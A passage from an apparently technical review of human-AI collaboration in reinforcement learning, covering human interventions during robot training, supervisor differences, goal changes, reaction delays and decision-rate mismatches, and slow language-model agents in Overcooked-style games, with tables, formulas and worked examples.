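1. A person controls the arm to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which train a classifier to give the reward.
2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
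3. The robot practises while the person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck.
4. The system stores the corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. Each update draws equally from the two sets, which gives the corrections extra weight.

The robot learns from the results of the corrections and does not have to copy them. The table compares it with a method that does copy them and had a similar amount of human help:

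| Task | Training time (hours) | Success when copying corrections (%) | Success with HIL-SERL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 |
| Plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26 | 100 |
| Fix the cable in a clip | 1.25 | 95 | 100 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 | 41 | 100 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2 | 100 |

People intervened less often as training went on and eventually stopped. When robots trained without interventions, even 200 demonstrations produced only 48% success on the memory card task and none on the dashboard task. But a robot that learned to flip an object in a pan without interventions succeeded every time, so the value of interventions depends on the task.

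Corrections can also mislead the agent. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task. The agent would credit the person's success to the situation before the takeover, and would overestimate its own chances of succeeding from there. In the shortcut example, the halts have the opposite effect and make a good action look worse.

### What people do when they step in

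Whether these methods work with ordinary users depends on when people intervene and how well they correct the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied both by having eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The researchers judged each moment using a separately trained policy and its value estimates.

The quality of the robot's latest action hardly distinguished the moments when people stepped in from the moments when they did not. People tended to intervene when progress had stalled for some time, so the step just before the takeover may not be the one that caused the trouble. With $V^*(s)$ for the estimated value of a situation, the researchers measure progress over the last $k$ steps as

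$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

In their model, people step in with probability $\alpha$ when $\Delta_t$ is below $\delta$, the least progress they accept, and with probability $\beta$ otherwise. Both probabilities are intervention rates taken from the data. On interventions held back for testing, the model identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, but only 17.5% of its predictions of an intervention were correct. For a model based on the robot's latest action, these figures were 45% and 11%.

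The corrections were often poor. People's actions during interventions led to routes about 3.2 times as long as the best available, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. In 30% of interventions, the robot ended up further from success than before.

The method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose therefore uses corrections as hints about what to try. It adds a bonus to the reward on steps when the person is in control. If the bonus spread backwards in the usual way, the robot would also come to value the failures that led up to the takeover. The method avoids this by learning two values:

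$$Q_{\text{task}} \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{opt}} \leftarrow r + \text{bonus} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

The robot chooses actions by $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but only $Q_{\text{task}}$, which contains no bonus, carries value back to earlier steps.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. The new method did best. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed, though they might have succeeded with longer training. On a real two-armed robot, the new method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while another method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation never did.

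Two other papers also move away from copying. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as reference signals that shape policy updates. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, and keeps the person as a backup for safety.

### Differences between supervisors

People differ in how long they wait before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each could intervene once per recording by giving the robot a new place to go. The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts, who gave the robot more time to recover.

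The researchers then simulated what would have happened next. After novices intervened, the robot did not explore clearly more of the tunnels than it did when left alone. It explored more after the other two groups intervened. Yet among those who answered, novices were as confident as experts. The study had few experts, and its analysis treats each person's four decisions as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

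Such differences could change what a robot learns. If a novice halts half of the trips through the shortcut and an expert halts a fifth, the learner that counts halts values the shortcut at 5 with the novice and 8 with the expert, and chooses different routes. RLIF depends especially on when people step in. In one simulated test, a robot hand learned to turn a pen under a supervisor that itself scored only about 10% of the reference level on the task. The hand scored 64 when the supervisor stepped in at bad moves and 28 when it stepped in at random.

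The choice of simulated supervisor can also change which method looks best. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' tests, HIL-SERL improved when interventions came at random and did worse when they followed bad actions. Of the three simulated supervisors, only the one that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking of the six methods as the tests with people.

An agent could account for these differences by including a person's habit of stepping in as part of the partner type $\theta$. Suppose 20% of a robot's moves are bad. One supervisor halts 90% of the bad moves and 60% of the good ones, while another halts 60% of the bad moves and 5% of the good ones. By Bayes' rule, a move halted by the first supervisor has a 27% chance of being bad, and a move halted by the second has a 75% chance. RLIF would give both halts the same −1. Teegavarapu and colleagues also fitted one version of their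 model to all eight participants, although the share of corrections that improved on the robot's own action ranged from 52% to 70%.

### When the goal itself changes

People sometimes step in because they now want something else, which was the reason for 5% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified. Zhou, Liu and Tang discuss changes of reward together with interventions, but an agent needs to handle the two differently. A correction is evidence about how to do the task, while a new goal replaces the reward $R$ and leaves the physical transitions $\mathcal{T}$ unchanged.

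Suppose a robot has learned to plug in a USB cable, and its user now wants the loose part of the cable in a clip. If the user pulls the cable away from the socket and the robot treats this as a correction, it will learn that moving towards the socket was a mistake. It may then do worse when someone next asks it to plug in a cable.

The designers can retrain the robot. In HIL-SERL, the two tasks had separate reward classifiers and policies, and learning to use the clip took an hour and a quarter. Recordings from the old task still show how the cable moves, but the designers would have to relabel them with the new reward before reusing them. Retraining makes sense for a factory that changes its product once a year, but not for a user who changes their mind halfway through a job.

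The alternative is to train one policy for many goals by giving it the current goal $G$ as an input:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{G}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R_G(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, G).$$

The robot can then switch as soon as someone gives it a new goal, if its training covered similar goals. HIL-SERL is flexible in a narrower way. It describes the arm's position relative to a starting point that varies during training, so a moved target looks much like a different start. Its robot could insert a memory card while someone moved the motherboard, but describing position this way would not help it switch from the socket to the clip.

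If nobody announces the new goal, the agent has to infer it. Say that 5% of interventions reflect a change of goal. A user who wants the clip would pull the cable towards it 90% of the time, and one who still wants the socket would do so 10% of the time, perhaps to untangle the cable. One pull raises the probability of a new goal from 5% to 32%, so an agent that switched after it would be wrong about two times in three. A second independent pull raises the probability to 81%.

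An agent could ask people for input instead of waiting for them to step in. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study, especially the novices, also preferred a robot that asks for help to one that relies on them to notice when it needs help.

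## Reaction times, decision rates and speeds of learning

The effective transition formula assumes that the agent and the person each take one action per timestep in response to the current state. But people respond to what they saw a fraction of a second ago and make only a few choices a second, even in games that update 30 times a second. They also learn from minutes of play, while most agents need the equivalent of days.

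These are three separate mismatches, and correcting one leaves the others in place:

- Reaction delay is the time between an event and the response to it.
- Decision rate is how often each partner chooses an action. A long delay does not imply a low rate, since a practised typist can press several keys in the time it takes to react to one letter.
- Speed of learning is how much play each partner needs before its behaviour improves.

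### Acting on old information

Suppose an agent in Overcooked sees each state three timesteps late. By the time it sees the state, it has already chosen three more actions, and it cannot yet see their effects. The observed state alone no longer determines the probabilities of what comes next. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard remedy, which is to add the unseen actions to the state:

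$$x_t = (s_{t-3},\, a_{t-3},\, a_{t-2},\, a_{t-1}).$$

The result is again an ordinary Markov decision process, but a much larger one. With six actions and a delay of three steps, each observed state has $6^3 = 216$ possible action histories. A delay of six steps gives 46,656. Delays in seeing and acting have the same effect and add up, so an agent that sees two steps late and acts one step late also has 216 histories.

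An agent can avoid this growth by ignoring the delay, which sometimes works well enough. It can also predict the current state from the actions whose effects it has not yet observed, and act on that prediction. If nothing in the environment is random, a perfect model predicts the current state exactly, and the delay does not lower the best achievable score.

A partner removes that guarantee. The agent knows its own last three actions but not its partner's. Its belief about the current state has to average over what the partner may have done:

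$$b(s_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{s_{t-2},\, s_{t-1}} P_\theta(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, P_\theta(s_{t-1} \mid s_{t-2}, a_{t-2})\, P_\theta(s_{t-2} \mid s_{t-3}, a_{t-3}).$$

Suppose a delay means that an agent must predict its partner's next three actions. If it predicts each action correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it predicts all three correctly only 51% of the time. A delay therefore makes a good partner model more valuable.

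Games between two people over the internet have a similar problem. In Multi-User Gymnasium's browser version of *Overcooked*, built for experiments, each key press takes effect three frames (about 100 milliseconds) late so that the other player's input has time to arrive. If the input arrives later than that, the software fills in that player's last action. If the real input was different, it rewinds the game and replays it correctly, which a robot in a real kitchen cannot do.

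People also react with a delay. A person with a delay of $d$ steps follows a policy $\pi_\theta(b_t \mid s_{t-d})$, so an agent predicting their actions has to remember what they could see $d$ steps ago. Liotet cites an average human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, or seven or eight frames at 30 frames a second. If an agent steps into a corridor, a person walking towards the agent keeps going for that long. An agent trained only with partners who react at once will predict that the person stops immediately.

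### Training partners with human delays

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) builds such delays into artificial training partners. It uses a version of Lunar Lander in which the agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the spacecraft alone. The game runs at 50 frames a second, so each frame lasts 20 milliseconds.

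Each partner has its own average delays, drawn from ranges based on research into human physiology:

| Limit | Frames | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Processing what it sees | 4 to 5.5 | 80 to 110 |
| Moving to press the key | 3 to 4 | 60 to 80 |
| Recovery before another new input | 6 to 7.5 | 120 to 150 |
| Shortest possible key press | 4 | 80 |

The first three vary from one action to the next, with occasional longer lapses. Releasing a key does not start a new set of delays, because stopping an action takes people less effort than starting one.

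The partners also miss small changes. Depending on the partner, a change in speed has to reach 7% to 11% before the partner notices it, with a fixed minimum at low speeds. The change is measured from the last speed the partner noticed, not from the previous frame, so a partner with a 10% threshold misses a gradual rise from 1.0 to 1.09 but notices it at 1.1. Tilt has a similar threshold, which is lower when the spacecraft is nearly upright because people judge angles best near the vertical.

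Simmons and colleagues trained 45 partners to land the spacecraft alone under these limits, keeping the ordinary reward in line with the theory of computational rationality. A solo player has six combinations of engine and thrusters, so a delay of eight frames would produce about 1.7 million action histories for each observed state. The partners therefore use recurrent networks to summarise the past. The researchers then froze the partners and trained the agent with a randomly chosen partner in each episode.

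To check whether the partners resembled people, the researchers had 20 beginners each play ten episodes of the game alone. They then compared the people with the programs on 22 measures of play and combined the differences into a single distance. The constrained partners were 4.12 from the people and the ordinary agents were 7.41, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the constrained partners 1.62 times and the ordinary agents 6.12 times.

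The constrained partners only partly resemble people. People took 286 milliseconds on average to correct a tilt, while the constrained partners took 131 and the ordinary agents 146. The partners may react this quickly because they still receive the exact speed of rotation, which lets them anticipate a tilt before they register it. They also left both controls idle less often than people did, 31% of the time compared with 45%.

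The researchers tested agents from four training methods with unfamiliar partners. Some came from the same procedure as the agent's training partners, and others came from the other three procedures:

| Agent's training | Score with partners from the same procedure | Score with partners from other procedures | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | 250.8 |
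| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | 251.7 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | 244.4 |
| Joint training with one partner | 242.7 | 222.7 | 227.7 |

Only the agent trained with constrained partners scored higher with partners from other procedures than with its own kind. Most of that rise probably occurred because constrained partners are harder to play with, as every agent scored lowest with them. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on partners from procedures that were new to both, this agent scored within 5 points of the other two population methods, a difference that could be due to chance, and 27.5 points above joint training. Practice with slow, imprecise partners therefore did not harm the agent's play with fast ones, but it gave no general advantage over the best alternatives.

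The method's value depends on how well it works with people, but the human study had not yet been done when the paper appeared. In the planned study, 100 people will play with all four kinds of agent. The results will also show whether the agents rank in the same order with people as they do in cross-play.

### One policy at two speeds

Many experiments slow the agent down to reduce the mismatch in decision rates. The version of Overcooked in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* runs at ten steps a second, while people typically take three or four actions a second. Its designers slowed their agents to match, but warn that this may have made it harder for the agents to plan ahead.

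*Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) tests the effect of slowing an agent without changing its policy. The agent used a single Overcooked policy trained by self-play. In the first study, it acted on every frame, its native speed. In the second, the time between its actions came from recordings of human pairs. The researchers recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those with missing data or no useful actions. This left 91 people who played with the fast agent, 85 with the slowed one, and 62 human pairs as a comparison for both studies. Everyone played 20 episodes.

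The researchers compared mixed teams with the better of the two uniform teams:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{X_{HC}}{\max(X_H, X_C)},$$

where $X_{HC}$, $X_H$ and $X_C$ are the average numbers of soups delivered by mixed teams, human pairs and AI pairs. A score above 1 would mean that people and the agent complement each other well enough to beat both kinds of uniform team. The score was 0.13 at native speed and 0.75 at human speed.

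That rise exaggerates the benefit, because slowing the agent also slowed the AI pairs in the denominator and removed their large lead over human pairs. If the fast AI pairs delivered 5.8 times as many soups as human pairs, the score would have risen from 0.13 to 0.75 without the mixed teams delivering any more soup. The paper does not give the delivery counts needed to check this. People paired with the slowed agent still delivered fewer soups than human pairs did ($p = 0.04$).

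The division of work is better evidence that speed matters. With the fast agent, people did more of every job (putting onions in the pot, dishing up and delivering) than the agent did. With the slowed agent, the roles were clearer. The agent contributed more to placing onions than to the other jobs, while people concentrated on dishing up and, to a lesser extent, delivering. A second score, which is higher when the partners share the work more evenly, rose from 1.27 with the fast agent to 1.39 with the slowed one ($p < 0.001$).

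The agent did less of the work when it could act faster, probably because it had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did. A person choosing at a normal pace stands still for many of the agent's frames at a time. Slowing the agent makes the person's behaviour more like that of its training partners. Roessling and colleagues propose training with partners of many different speeds, which would address the problem without slowing the agent.

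The two speeds were tested in separate studies, so differences between the people who signed up may explain part of the change. Randomly assigning people to one speed or the other would rule this out.

### Actions that last for different lengths of time

Another way to lower an agent's decision rate is to make each decision last longer, most simply by repeating one move for a fixed number of frames. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), an Overcooked agent tested with a copy of itself chose an action only once every five frames. Liotet mentions the same method for agents that need more than one timestep to choose.

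A temporally extended action can also be a whole job, such as fetching an onion, that ends when the job is done. The learning rule then has to count how long each job took. For a job $o$ that lasts $k$ timesteps, its value is

$$Q(s_t, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s_{t+k}, o')\right].$$

Suppose one job earns 20 points at the end of ten timesteps, another earns 12 at the end of four, and the agent can repeat either indefinitely. In 20 timesteps, the first earns 40 points and the second 60. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the long job is worth 31 under the formula and the short one 55, so the agent correctly chooses the short job. If it discounted once per job and ignored $k$, it would choose the long job, because 20 is more than 12.

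The agent and the person rarely start and finish their jobs at the same time. When the agent is ready to choose its next job, the person may be halfway to the dishes, so the agent needs information about what the person is doing and roughly how long it will take. Committing to a long job also adds a delay. If the agent sets off on an eight-step trip for an onion and the person fills the pot after two steps, the agent wastes the other six unless it can abandon the trip.

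### Language models that are slower than people

Most agents trained by reinforcement learning are too fast for people, but agents that run on large language models can be too slow. A model that reasons at length before each move may finish only after its partner has changed the situation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, tested language models in a harder version of Overcooked, in which the cooks make burgers, beef can burn, and missed orders lose points. Each timestep lasts a quarter of a second. When a language model chose every job by itself, small models answered quickly but often chose useless jobs, while models that reasoned at length chose too late. All of them scored lower than a short set of hand-written rules.

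The researchers' own system, DPT-Agent, therefore combines the two:

1. The rules choose the next job, and a route planner turns it into moves. They never wait for the language model.
2. In the meantime, the model reads the record of the game and describes the partner's habits in words.
3. It uses this description and the score to revise a set of guidelines for its own play.
4. It turns the guidelines into short pieces of code that change the rules.

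OpenAI's o3-mini, on its highest reasoning setting, averaged −43 points with rule-based partners when it used ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning and acting, and it contributed nothing to the team's work. The same model averaged 55 points in DPT-Agent.

In a test with 68 students, all the systems used the smaller GPT-4o-mini and had fast rules to fall back on. People averaged 112 points with DPT-Agent in one kitchen and 161 in the other, compared with at most 99 and 120 with the two older methods. When DPT-Agent ran without the description of the partner's habits, the averages were 103 and 152. These last differences are only slightly larger than the standard errors, so the experiment provides better evidence for thinking in the background than for modelling the partner. Much of the performance also came from the rules, and according to the paper, slow models do not consistently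 beat the rules alone.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) takes a similar approach with AgileThinker, which runs quick and slow reasoning side by side. It did better than either kind alone as the games got harder and faster. But the designers have to decide in advance how to balance thinking and acting, and the right balance depends on the situation. A cook can think for longer while the soup is cooking than when someone is waiting to get past.

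In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to decide how long to think. They measured time in tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one after another. After a set number of tokens, the game moved on whether or not the model had chosen an action. The model received new observations while it was still reasoning, so it could revise its reasoning in response. The researchers began training with 1,600 tokens per game step and gradually reduced the number.

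In one test, each model had to cross a road and come back, a task it had not trained on, with only 50 tokens per step. A model trained in a game that paused until it answered failed every time because it was still thinking when a car hit it. A model trained with a fixed limit on its thinking always acted in time but succeeded in only 24% of attempts. The new method succeeded in 69% of attempts and failed by acting too late in 19%. At 100 tokens a second, 50 tokens would take half a second, or two timesteps in the burger kitchen. Schneider and colleagues tested only single-player games, so the model never had to adjust to a partner acting while it thought.

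### Pauses as information

A partner's timing can also carry information, as it does in the card game The Mind. Two players hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and have to play them all in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. If the last card played was 20 and a player holds 40, the player has to judge how long to wait in case the partner holds a lower card. The longer the partner waits, the more likely the partner's lowest card is higher than 40.

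Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, had 150 people and a range of AI models play a version of this game with programs. Some of these programs wait in proportion to the gap between cards, starting at half a second per number, which makes 10 seconds for a gap of 20. Others use Bayes' rule to treat the partner's silence as evidence, and play once they are 85% confident of holding the lower card. Some programs of each kind also adjust their tempo $\tau$ after every card:

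$$\hat\tau_i = 0.7\,\hat\tau_{i-1} + 0.3\,\frac{t_i}{c_i - c_{i-1}},$$

where $t_i$ is the wait before card $c_i$. If the partner takes one second per number, and only the partner's cards are counted, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.76 and 0.83 over three cards.

The Bayesian strategy best described both people and the strongest models. Those models played the cards in order at least as successfully as people, but people adapted more to their partner's timing over the game. Even models that used the same real-time screen as the human players did not adapt efficiently.

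This suggests that slowing an agent with pauses unrelated to its decisions could mislead people, who may think the agent is unsure or is letting them go first. Nobody has tested whether this happened in the Overcooked experiment, where the agent's pauses matched people's in length but may have had different causes.

### Days of training and minutes of play

Roessling and colleagues trained their policy for 5 million timesteps. They do not give the frame rate, but the human-AI example for Multi-User Gymnasium, their research group's platform, runs at 30 frames a second. At that rate, 5 million timesteps is about 46 hours of continuous play.

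Each participant played 20 episodes. At the default episode length in CoGrid's *Overcooked*, the software behind the game, of 1,000 timesteps, this is 20,000 timesteps, or about 11 minutes. By this rough estimate, the agent had 250 times as much practice as the person. The comparison makes people seem to learn somewhat faster than they do, because they already know what a kitchen is for and how other people tend to move around one.

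Computers easily make up for this difference when no person is involved. McDonald and Gonzalez report that CoGrid can run 5.6 million timesteps a second on one graphics processor by playing 1,024 games at once. It could therefore play the 5 million timesteps in under a second, not counting policy updates. A person playing at 30 frames a second supplies data almost 200,000 times more slowly. If the agent needed only 1% of its original training timesteps to adjust to a new person, collecting them would take 28 minutes, longer than the session.

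For this reason, most agents stop learning before they work with people and can then adapt only by using a memory of recent play, whereas the people keep learning. In McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, 18 human pairs delivered more soups over their 20 episodes, while the scores of 23 people paired with a fixed self-play agent stayed flat. Those 23 people still gradually took over more of the deliveries. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the scores did not show what these people had learned because the agent could do most of the task alone.

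When both partners learn at once, each again has to adapt to a partner that keeps changing. For their joint-training comparison, Simmons and colleagues had the two programs take turns, with one learning for 20,000 timesteps, or about 85 episodes, while the other stayed fixed. They warn that much shorter turns would leave this problem in place, while much longer ones would let each program overfit to the other's current habits. Designers cannot use this schedule with a person, because a person will not keep the same approach for 85 episodes and may change it after one.
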